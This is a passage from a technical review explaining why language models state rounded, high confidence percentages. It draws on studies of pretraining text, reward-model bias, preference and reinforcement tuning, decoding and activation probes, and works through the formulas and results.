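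Some evidence suggests that models learn people's conventions for probabilities as well as their favourite digits. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. They then put similar questions to ten models. Seven agreed with the most common human readings of the phrases better than the average person did. The researchers knew of no similar task in the public data for instruction and preference tuning, so pretraining is the likelier source of the skill, though they left its origin open.

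The models used fewer values than the people did, even though each person could choose only multiples of five. This is partly because the comparison was between 94 different people and single models under greedy decoding. Sampling tokens at random made the answers more varied for most models, but not for GPT-4.

For statements that were easy to check, six of the models also gave the same phrases numbers that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, although the question was only about the speaker's belief. Both habits learned from text and knowledge of the subject can therefore affect the number a model writes.

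### Tracing a stated confidence back to training texts

Another way to study the role of the training text is to look for the passages that most affected a particular reply. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed a method for this, TracVC, to learn whether a model's confidence depends more on texts about the question's subject or on texts that are merely about confidence. The method requires access to the training data, so they applied it mainly to OLMo, a family of models whose data are public.

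The model first answers a question and then states the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct. TracVC then searches the training data for two groups of ten texts. The texts in the content group share the most words with the question and answer, and those in the confidence group share the most words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave.

The method then estimates how much each text influenced the reply by comparing gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each of a model's internal numbers would alter the training penalty for a given text. If a training text d and the exchange c, which contains the question, the answer and the stated confidence, have gradients that point in similar directions, then training on d should also have made c more probable. TracVC measures the similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

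$$\psi(d, c) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_d \rVert \, \lVert g_c \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To keep the computation manageable, Xia and colleagues used only the gradients for the numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

Finally, the method compares every content text with every confidence text, giving 100 pairs per question. In each pair, the text with the higher similarity wins. The score is the content texts' total wins across all questions divided by the confidence texts' total wins.

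The table gives the results for 4,817 questions from five sets. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning and preference tuning.

| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both | Pairs won by content texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |

The texts that only talk about confidence had the advantage in OLMo2-13B, and the texts about the subject had it in the two smaller models. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, and they suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to such surface patterns. The last column, calculated from the ratios, shows that the differences are moderate. One model with 13 billion parameters is also too few to support a suggestion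 about size. OLMo2-7B and OLMo-7B were almost equal when only pretraining texts were counted, so most of the difference between them comes from post-training.

Similar gradients are weak evidence that a text influenced a reply. To establish that it did, researchers would have to retrain the model without the text and see whether the reply changed. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from gradients sometimes predict the result of such retraining badly, so they draw conclusions only from totals over many questions. The search also matches words rather than meaning, so it can miss relevant texts that are worded differently. A single text can belong to both groups.

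The answer can depend on how the results are summarized. For more than half of the questions put to OLMo2-13B, the most influential text was a pretraining text about confidence, but the ten content texts had the higher average similarity.

The researchers also repeated the calculation after removing the stated confidence from the exchange. The ratios hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But a result that is almost the same without the number does little to explain why the model wrote 0.95 rather than 0.6 or 0.93. TracVC therefore offers some support for the idea that general talk about confidence affects these replies, but very little for the narrower claim that frequent percentages make the numbers round.

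### What happens on an unusual scale

Researchers can also test the explanation without access to the training data, by changing the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, a model that is 90 percent sure should write 66, and on a scale from 60 to 100 it should write 96. If it has a strong habit of writing certain numbers, it will tend to write those instead.

Dai and Wang gave their six models the same questions as before, but with five scales that had unusual limits. The prompt always described the lowest number as no confidence at all and the highest as absolute certainty. Some figures in this paper are arithmetically impossible, so the results below are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size. The second column shows the share of answers that would be multiples of five if a model used every whole number on the scale equally often. The other two columns give the lowest and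 highest shares that the six models actually produced.

| Scale | Multiples of five if spread evenly | Multiples of five in the answers | Answers outside the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21% | 88.7–96.5% | 0–0.1% |
| 0–97 | 20% | 85.3–93.8% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0–73 | 20% | 71.2–82.6% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 14–86 | 21% | 68.5–80.1% | 2.4–6.5% |
| 7–79 | 19% | 69.8–81.2% | 2.1–6.1% |
| 3–38 | 19% | 58.3–68.4% | 8.6–21.2% |

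Multiples of five became less common on the unusual scales but were still at least three times as common as they would be if answers were spread evenly. The familiar limits of 0 and 100 therefore cannot be the only reason for the rounding. Part of the drop on the scale from 3 to 38 may come from the counting method, which treats only multiples of five inside the scale as round. Qwen3-30B's share of round answers fell from 95.3 to 68.4 percent on that scale, but 21.2 percent of its answers were outside the scale and could not count as round.

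A person might say 60 or 65 on a scale from 0 to 73 to avoid implying more precision than the estimate has. A model that still gives multiples of five on such a scale may favour those numbers because they are frequent in text, or it may have learned the general habit of rounding estimates on any scale. Both tendencies could come from pretraining, but only the first depends on how often each number occurs.

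Answers outside the scale could help to decide between the explanations, since they break an explicit instruction. On the scale from 3 to 38, an answer counted as outside only if it missed the limits by more than 5 percent of the scale's width, so it had to be at least 40 or at most 1. An answer of 40 could be 38 rounded up. An answer of 90 would mean the model had gone back to the ordinary scale, which is much better evidence of a fixed habit. The published rates combine the two cases.

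In another test, Dai and Wang kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. Raising it to 20 changed little. On the 60–100 scale, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in all six models, and the values stayed bunched near the top. Dai and Wang measured the bunching by how much of the scale the middle 90 percent of the confidence values covered. For GPT-5.2, this share fell from 12.4 percent on the 0–100 scale to 7.2 percent on the 60–100 scale.

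Neither of the simplest explanations fits these two figures. On the ordinary scale, GPT-5.2's answers covered 12.4 points. If it had kept writing the same numbers, they would have covered 31 percent of the new scale, which is 40 points wide. If it had converted its confidence to the new scale correctly, they would have covered 12.4 percent. They covered 7.2 percent, or about 3 points. The other five models also covered a smaller share of the new scale than of the old one, and Qwen3-30B's answers spanned just over one point. A habit of writing certain numbers can explain why the models stayed near the top, but something else must have made their answers more alike.

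### Token probabilities and the scale from 0 to 20

Greedy decoding could create much of the rounding by itself, as in the invented example where a probability of 71 percent led to the same number every time. Dai and Wang checked this with two models on MMLU by drawing tokens at random instead. The share of multiples of five fell only from 94.2 to 88.1 percent of answers for GPT-5.2, and from 88.7 to 81.4 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the rounding is therefore already present in the token probabilities.

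They also examined those probabilities directly in Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. At the point where the model writes its confidence, they took the most probable tokens and added up the probabilities of those that stood for multiples of five. The totals were 92.4 percent for Llama and 94.1 percent for Qwen on the ordinary scale, and 67.3 and 69.8 percent on a scale from 0 to 20. Across the conditions, the totals closely tracked the share of round numbers in the answers, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91.

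Dai and Wang take this as evidence that the frequency of numbers in pretraining text causes the rounding. But a model writes its answers by selecting from these probabilities, so the two measures would agree whatever had produced the probabilities. Instruction tuning on replies full of round numbers could have the same result. The Qwen figures also have a technical problem. Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family, writes 95 as two tokens, and a first token of 9 could begin 90, 93 or 95. The calculation would have to combine the probabilities from both steps, but the paper describes only one.

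The scale from 0 to 20 matters for another reason, because Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to the usual one. They compared five scales that start at 0 and end at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. To score them, they converted each confidence to a fraction of the scale and chose a cut-off, such as 0.9, above which an answer counts as highly confident. If H is the share of right answers above the cut-off and F the share of wrong ones, their measure of discrimination is

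$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If 80 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones are above the cut-off, the result is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. If the two shares are equal, it is 0. The researchers then divided this by a second quantity, d′, which should represent how well the model performs the task itself. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's confidence makes full use of the information behind its answers.

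The ratio was highest on the scale from 0 to 20 for all six main models and for Llama 3 8B, which the researchers added for this test. It was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than on the ordinary scale. For example, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. The ECE also fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main models. For GPT-5.2, the scale from 0 to 20 had the same advantage with a prompt that told the model to act as a careful forecaster and with one that reversed the meaning of the scale's two ends.

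The usual analysis calculates d′ from performance on the task, without using confidence. In this paper, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the confidence values of right and wrong answers and differ only in the cut-off. Their ratio therefore mostly compares one cut-off with another, and a higher value need not mean that the model is better at detecting its own errors.

The cut-offs also fall differently on the coarser scales. With a cut-off of 0.9, 95 and 100 count as highly confident on the ordinary 0–100 scale, as do 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, but only 10 does on the 0–10 scale. This may partly explain why the 0–5 and 0–10 scales scored lower than the 0–20 scale. It does not affect the comparison between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, but the AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would be a more reliable basis for that comparison too.

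The scale from 0 to 20 reduced the clustering on round numbers but did not remove it. The models did not simply convert their usual numbers to the new scale. GPT-5.2's most common percentage, 95, corresponds to 19, and 90 corresponds to 18. Neither is a multiple of five, yet 61.3 percent of its confidence scores on MMLU were multiples of five. The scale has only five such values (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20), which would make up 24 percent of the total if scores were spread evenly. Developers considering this scale should first test it on their own model and questions.

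### Models that hardly round, and a missing experiment

The frequency of numbers in text cannot fully explain the rounding, because some models hardly round at all. On the lifespan task of Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 used almost only multiples of five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no preference for them. The pretraining texts of both models presumably contain plenty of round percentages, so the difference must come at least partly from something else, such as later training or the way the model arrives at its number. The written reasoning before the answers may play a role. If it contains a calculation that ends in 53.4 percent, then 53 becomes a very probable next number, however rare it is in ordinary text.

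The evidence that pretraining causes the rounding comes from similarities between models' answers and human writing, gradients that point in similar directions, and experiments that changed only the prompt. None of these studies trained a model on text with altered percentages. A direct test would train two small models on the same text, but with many of the round percentages in one copy replaced by nearby values, such as 94 or 96 for 95. Both models would then go through the same instruction tuning, with no percentages in the examples, since a model with pretraining alone may not state a confidence when asked. If the model trained on the altered text wrote clearly fewer multiples of five, the frequencies in the text would be a cause of the rounding. If both models rounded equally, the cause would have to be a more general habit of estimating in round numbers or a later stage of training.

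## Why the numbers are high: what preference tuning rewards

Preference tuning is the most common explanation for high stated confidence. If people prefer replies that sound sure, tuning makes those replies more likely, and a reply that ends in "95%" sounds surer than one that ends in "60%".

### How a small preference can move the number

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Each reply has a score R, and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer reply A to reply B:

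$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible, so a high score reflects whatever people tend to choose, which may include a confident tone as well as a correct answer.

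To keep the language model from changing too much as they tune it towards high scores, developers subtract a penalty that grows as its probabilities move away from the original ones. With π₀(y) for the original probability of a reply y and π(y) for the new one, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives

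$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Tuning multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose that three replies give the same answer and differ only in the stated confidence. People slightly prefer higher numbers, so the reward model adds a bonus of 0.5 for 80 and 1 for 95. With β = 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

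| Stated confidence | Probability before | Bonus | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.30 |
| 95 | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.62 |

The mean stated confidence rises from 78.5 to 87.6 percent. Under greedy decoding the change is larger, because the model always outputs 80 before tuning and 95 afterwards. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, the probability of outputting 95 would be 0.83.

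The calculation is the same for right and wrong answers because the bonus depends only on the number. A reward model that could recognize wrong answers might reverse the bonuses for them, which would make 60 the most likely number on those answers.

The formula also shows how tuning can raise the numbers without making them less round. If 94 starts with a tenth of the probability of 95 and receives almost the same bonus, it will still have about a tenth of 95's probability after tuning. Since actual training usually stops before it reaches the optimum the formula describes, the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

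### Do reward models prefer high numbers?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They added a line to each reply stating a random confidence, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) on a scale from 0 to 10.

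When two replies were identical except for their stated confidence, the reward models consistently preferred the reply with the higher number, even for the worse replies. When the worse reply had the high number and the better reply had the low one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than they did without any numbers. Every reward model tested had this bias, though its strength varied. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence.

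The preference for high numbers on worse replies is the most important result, because a good reply may deserve a high number. But a worse reply in such a collection can be correct and merely less helpful, so the test does not directly measure how reward models treat confident errors. Leng and colleagues also note that reward models' training data rarely contain requests for a confidence score. The models probably learned the bias from other signs of confidence in the replies.

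The high numbers may come partly from the people who compare the replies. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four public data sets used to train a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", occurred in 4.47 percent of the preferred texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. The annotators thus slightly preferred plain statements to expressions of either uncertainty or certainty.

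These differences are small, and the texts that expressed doubt may have been worse in other ways. The reward model had a much stronger bias against doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the last two scores implies that people should prefer the certain phrase about 94 percent of the time. In the data, annotators chose uncertain texts only 8 percent less often than certain ones.

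Disliking doubt affects the numbers differently from liking certainty. If people in the example above dislike 60 but are indifferent between 80 and 95, then 80 and 95 each earn a bonus of 1, and the probabilities of 60, 80 and 95 become 0.05, 0.54 and 0.41. Answers of 60 almost disappear, but 80 remains more common than 95.

If reward models are biased against doubt, that can explain why low values are rare, but not why so many answers are at 95 or 100. That would also require reward models to prefer 95 to 80. Leng and colleagues compared only very low numbers with high ones, so their test doesn't show whether reward models have this preference.

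### Tuning one model with different rewards

Leng and colleagues also compared two instruction-tuned models with preference-tuned versions of the same models. The developers had tuned one with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning, and the other with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the language model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the instruction-tuned versions used a wider range of confidence scores, while the preference-tuned versions mostly used the highest ones. The pattern was similar on five other question sets.

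The researchers then tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves with PPO, starting from instruction-tuned versions that had had no preference tuning. They trained four versions of each model on about 20,000 prompts:

- Standard tuning used an ordinary reward model and no requests for confidence.
- Tuning with confidence requests used the same reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence from 0 to 10.
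- PPO-M used the prompts with confidence requests and a corrected reward model.
- PPO-C used the ordinary reward model but adjusted its scores according to the stated confidence.

To correct the reward model for PPO-M, Leng and colleagues trained it further on pairs of better and worse replies, each with a high and a low confidence. They kept mainly pairs that differed clearly in quality, because two replies to a math problem can reach the same correct answer by different routes. The training penalty was

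$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R_{\text{better, high}} - R_{\text{better, low}}\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(R_{\text{worse, low}} - R_{\text{worse, high}}\bigr)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The penalty shrinks when the reward model prefers high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones.

PPO-C first removes the stated confidence from the reply and scores the rest. It then compares this score, r, with a running average of recent scores, r̄. With s for the stated confidence as a fraction of the scale, the adjusted reward is

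$$r + 2\,(r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. A reply with a score of 1.5 then gets a reward of 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 9, and 1.6 if it states 6. A reply with a score of 0.5 gets 0.1 at a confidence of 9 and 0.4 at 6. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward only when a reply scores above average.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning, averaged over six question sets. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is an upper bound on the model's mean stated confidence.

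| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Upper limit of mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 94.1% |
| Standard preference tuning | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 95.2% |
| Tuning with confidence requests | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 91.9% |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 86.9% |

Standard preference tuning raised the upper limit by only about one point. Llama 3 8B's ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (six question sets, with and without written reasoning), although the paper concludes that the tuning made calibration worse. Accuracy usually rose more than stated confidence did.

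Asking for confidence during tuning had a much larger effect, raising the limit to 99.7 percent. On GSM8K and an object-counting task, the ECE equalled the share of wrong answers and the AUROC was 0.50, as they would for a model that always stated 10 out of 10.

PPO-M used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model, yet its limit was almost eight points lower. This is good evidence that the bias in the ordinary reward model raises stated confidence. It also suggests why standard tuning had so little effect. The model was never asked for its confidence during that tuning, so the reward could influence the number only indirectly. Companies rarely publish their tuning prompts, so outsiders usually cannot tell how often a commercial model had to state its confidence during preference tuning.

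Both corrections lowered the ECE, but Llama 3 8B's confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right. On TruthfulQA, its most common confidence score was 10 after standard tuning and 9 after PPO-M, so the scores still clustered, but one point lower. Mistral 7B improved more when it reasoned in writing, with an AUROC on GSM8K of 0.60 after PPO-M, compared with 0.52 after standard tuning.

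Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M penalty to DPO, and this version, CDPO, improved discrimination more clearly. When Mistral 7B reasoned in writing on GSM8K, its AUROC rose from 0.53 with ordinary DPO to 0.72 with CDPO, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19.

The corrections did little harm to the models' general abilities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, Llama 3 8B got 8.00 after standard tuning, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Using PPO-M and PPO-C together was no better than using one of them.

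PPO-M only distinguishes high numbers from low ones. With PPO-C, the adjustment changes linearly with the stated confidence, so the best number is always 10 for a reply that scores above average and 0 for one that scores below average. Neither method therefore teaches a model to state 70 percent when it has a 70 percent chance of being right.

Preference tuning can also lower stated confidence if the training pairs favour lower numbers. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) used DPO to bring stated confidence closer to the confidence implied by the model's token probabilities. Afterwards, Mistral 7B's stated confidence was between 40 and 50 percent on most questions, and Llama 3.2 3B's shifted to between 0 and 50 percent. Gemma 2 9B's hardly changed.

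Preference tuning changes a model's token probabilities as well as its stated confidence, so high stated values are not necessarily less reliable than those probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of preference-tuned models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### High values before preference tuning

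Preference tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because stated confidence is often high before it starts. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had an upper limit of 94.1 percent but answered 51 percent of the questions correctly. Its ECE of 0.43 implies that its confidence was far above its accuracy on most question sets.

Instruction tuning could raise stated confidence through imitation. The people who write example replies usually know the answer or look it up, so a model may learn to sound sure even when it does not know the answer. Some example replies also come from other language models. Vicuna 13B's developers, for example, did no preference tuning, but they trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which had been preference-tuned. Vicuna mostly stated values between 80 and 100 percent in the 2023 test by Xiong and colleagues, and it may have learned this from ChatGPT's replies.

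GPT-3 also stated high values in that test, but OpenAI offered pretrained, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of it. Its result counts against the preference explanation only if the researchers used a version without preference tuning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison with pretrained models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They asked 16 pretrained and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families for a confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, the ECE averaged 0.191 for the pretrained models and 0.287 for the instruction-tuned ones. But the smaller pretrained models often gave values around 8 or 10, while the larger ones varied more. Some of the clustering at high values therefore exists before either kind of tuning.

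The difference in ECE is hard to interpret because the two groups had different prompts. The pretrained models' prompts contained two answered questions with confidences of 5 and 6, or of 4 and 5, while the instruction-tuned models' prompt contained a single sample score of 2. Zhang and colleagues found that very high sample scores pushed the answers towards 8 to 10, so the lower scores in these prompts may have reduced the stated confidence of both groups.

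The instruction-tuned models were also somewhat less accurate. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, they averaged about 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the pretrained models. Lower accuracy raises the ECE of an overconfident model even if its stated confidence stays the same.

This comparison also cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning, because some models in the instruction-tuned group, such as the chat versions of Llama 2, had gone through both.

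The sample scores are a problem in any test of pretrained models, because such models may not state a confidence without examples, and the examples may influence the numbers they give. The pretrained Llama 3 8B gave no confidence in Cacioli's test, but his prompt contained only a question and a space for the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model, among others, with examples, so researchers can get numbers from pretrained models this way.

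The change between training stages is easier to see in words than in percentages. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked pretrained, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of GPT-3 to express their certainty in their own words. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the preference-tuned version used more expressions of certainty. This fits the annotators' bias against doubt. It does not show that percentages change at the same stage, because a model can write "I think" and still state 90 percent.

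Pretrained models do not reliably express doubt where they should, either. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested GPT-2, which had no preference tuning, on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Words of doubt appeared in only a few percent of its answers and were not significantly more common on the unfamiliar questions. The test had only 30 questions in English and could have missed a small difference, but it gives no evidence that preference tuning removed a well-developed ability to express doubt.

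*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors after each training stage of Tülu 3, an open model. The comparison suggests that instruction tuning and later training both contribute to these errors. Instruction tuning alone increased them from 63 to 258, or from 0.28 to 1.16 percent of answers. In the open models the paper examined, DPO and reinforcement learning then increased them further, in one case by a factor of 13.7. However, the paper's evidence for growing confidence comes from token probabilities, so stated percentages may not have changed in the same way.

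The most informative comparison would be between the pretrained, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model, all given the same prompt for a percentage. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests comparing these three stages as a next step. For now, the best-supported view is that instruction-tuned models can already state high values, and that preference tuning raises them further, especially when the tuning prompts ask the model to state its confidence.

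### Rewards for correct answers alone

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. The reward often depends only on whether that answer is right, as in the training done for *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026). Such a reward does not favour confident text, but it does not penalise overconfidence in a wrong answer either. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers wrongly gets 0 whether it states 95 percent confidence or 20.

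All replies with the same answer have the same reward, so by the formula for the optimum, tuning multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Right answers become more common, but for any given answer the relative probabilities of 60, 80 and 95 don't change, and in the earlier example they would remain 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In practice the stated percentages may still drift, because training for one purpose can change other parts of a model's behaviour, but the reward does not correct them.

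Preference tuning can worsen calibration even when the preferred replies are the correct ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same data with different methods. Supervised training on correct answers gave good calibration, while DPO and reinforcement learning made it worse. In the DPO training for classification tasks, the preferred reply was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label, so the result there was not due to annotators preferring a confident tone. The result may not apply to percentages that a model states on request.

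Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning still give high confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values for wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale.

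A reward can penalize false confidence. Wang and colleagues tested one that subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is then about 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95, but only 0.36 at 0.6. When they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise and the model still stated only a few different confidence values.

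They explain this by the way reinforcement learning works. A model tries out replies and learns only from those it writes, so a number that it rarely writes gets little training. If the model writes the number i with probability π_i, and u_i is the average reward for doing so, the push towards that number is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where ū is the average reward over all the numbers the model might write.

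Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right and writes 0.95 in 99 percent of cases and 0.3 in the remaining 1 percent. The average penalty is 0.63 for 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.3, so 0.3 is much better, but the push towards it is only about 0.004. If the model wrote both numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. A reward that favours low values can therefore take a long time to bring them back once earlier training has made them rare.

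## How the model produces the number, and what it knows but does not say

A stated confidence begins as a set of probabilities over many possible numbers, but the model writes only one number. Suppose that after an answer, a model gives 95 a probability of 0.40, 90 a probability of 0.35 and 70 a probability of 0.25. Greedy decoding always writes 95, although the average, weighted by probability, is lower:

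$$0.40 \times 95 + 0.35 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 70 = 87$$

After another answer, the same three numbers might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, with an average of 94.1. The model writes 95 again, so a reader sees the same confidence for two answers whose averages differ by seven points. Averaging over the possible numbers would show that difference, though neither average has to match the chance that its answer is right.

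The written number can hide even more when a model produces it digit by digit. Suppose now that 70 has a probability of 0.40, 95 has 0.35 and 90 has 0.25. The most probable number is 70, but the most probable first digit is 9, at 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Greedy decoding therefore picks 9, then 5 because it is more probable than 0, and the model writes 95. Because 90 and 95 are both common values, their combined probability can lead the model to write one of them even when another number is more probable than either.

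### When the model forms its confidence

Researchers examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at every token, to see what happens before the final choice. The model has a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations at a token using only those at that token and earlier ones. The last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model forms its confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and with TriviaQA questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request for a confidence in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because information flows only forward through the text, the activations at the line break cannot depend on the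 request. If they affect the stated confidence, the model has evaluated its answer before being asked to.

The researchers changed the activations in four ways:

- They added the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, a technique called steering. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the reply, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break, it did nothing.
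- They overwrote the answer with averages from other questions, which pushed confidence down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, brought back 24.3 percent of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token brought back none.
- They moved the line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence in an unrelated answer, and activations from a high-confidence question raised it.
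- They blocked the flow of information between tokens, using a shorter prompt with a scale from 0 to 9. When the final colon could not draw on the line break, the number changed in about 21 percent of cases. When it could not draw on the question and answer, the number changed in about 10 percent, the same as when they blocked an irrelevant token.

The model thus seems to evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result and retrieve it when asked. The partial recovery of 24.3 percent suggests other routes contribute too. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

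The stored evaluation contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, such as their mean and minimum, together explained only 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent. This extra information helps to predict the stated number, but does not necessarily indicate whether the answer is right. The mean token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

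Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma with a scale from 0 to 100, in Qwen2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Magistral chose the highest confidence class about 92 percent of the time. Its written reasoning also carried information about confidence, so overwriting the line break alone made no difference. The researchers did not vary the wording within each format, for example by telling the model to sound uncertain, so it is unclear whether confidence is already high when the model stores its evaluation or becomes high when the model converts it to a number.

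### Separate directions for correctness and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) attribute the fault to how the model converts its confidence to a number. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with three kinds of prompt. One asked only for an answer, another only for how sure the model was that it could solve the problem, and a third for both. They measured accuracy by having the model answer each question 50 times.

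A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights chosen to predict some quantity as well as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. In the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions of one probe had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

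That figure alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. A stricter check gave the same result. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent of its predictive power, depending on the layer.

They could also move the stated confidence by steering:

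$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h stands for the activations, v for the direction of high confidence and α for the strength of the change. Changing the activations along a direction taken from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B moved the mean stated confidence of the instruction-tuned version from 87.8 percent to 11.4 percent at α = −0.75, and to 95.8 percent at α = 0.75. The direction therefore survives instruction tuning and affects the stated confidence.

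It is less certain what the direction represents. The researchers used eleven versions of the prompt to get a wide range of values, and one version told the model to assign most problems a confidence below 20. The difference between high and low cases may therefore come as much from the model following such instructions as from its uncertainty about a question. The baselines are also inconsistent. Llama's mean confidence on MMLU without steering is 48.5 percent in one of the paper's tables and 18.7 percent in another.

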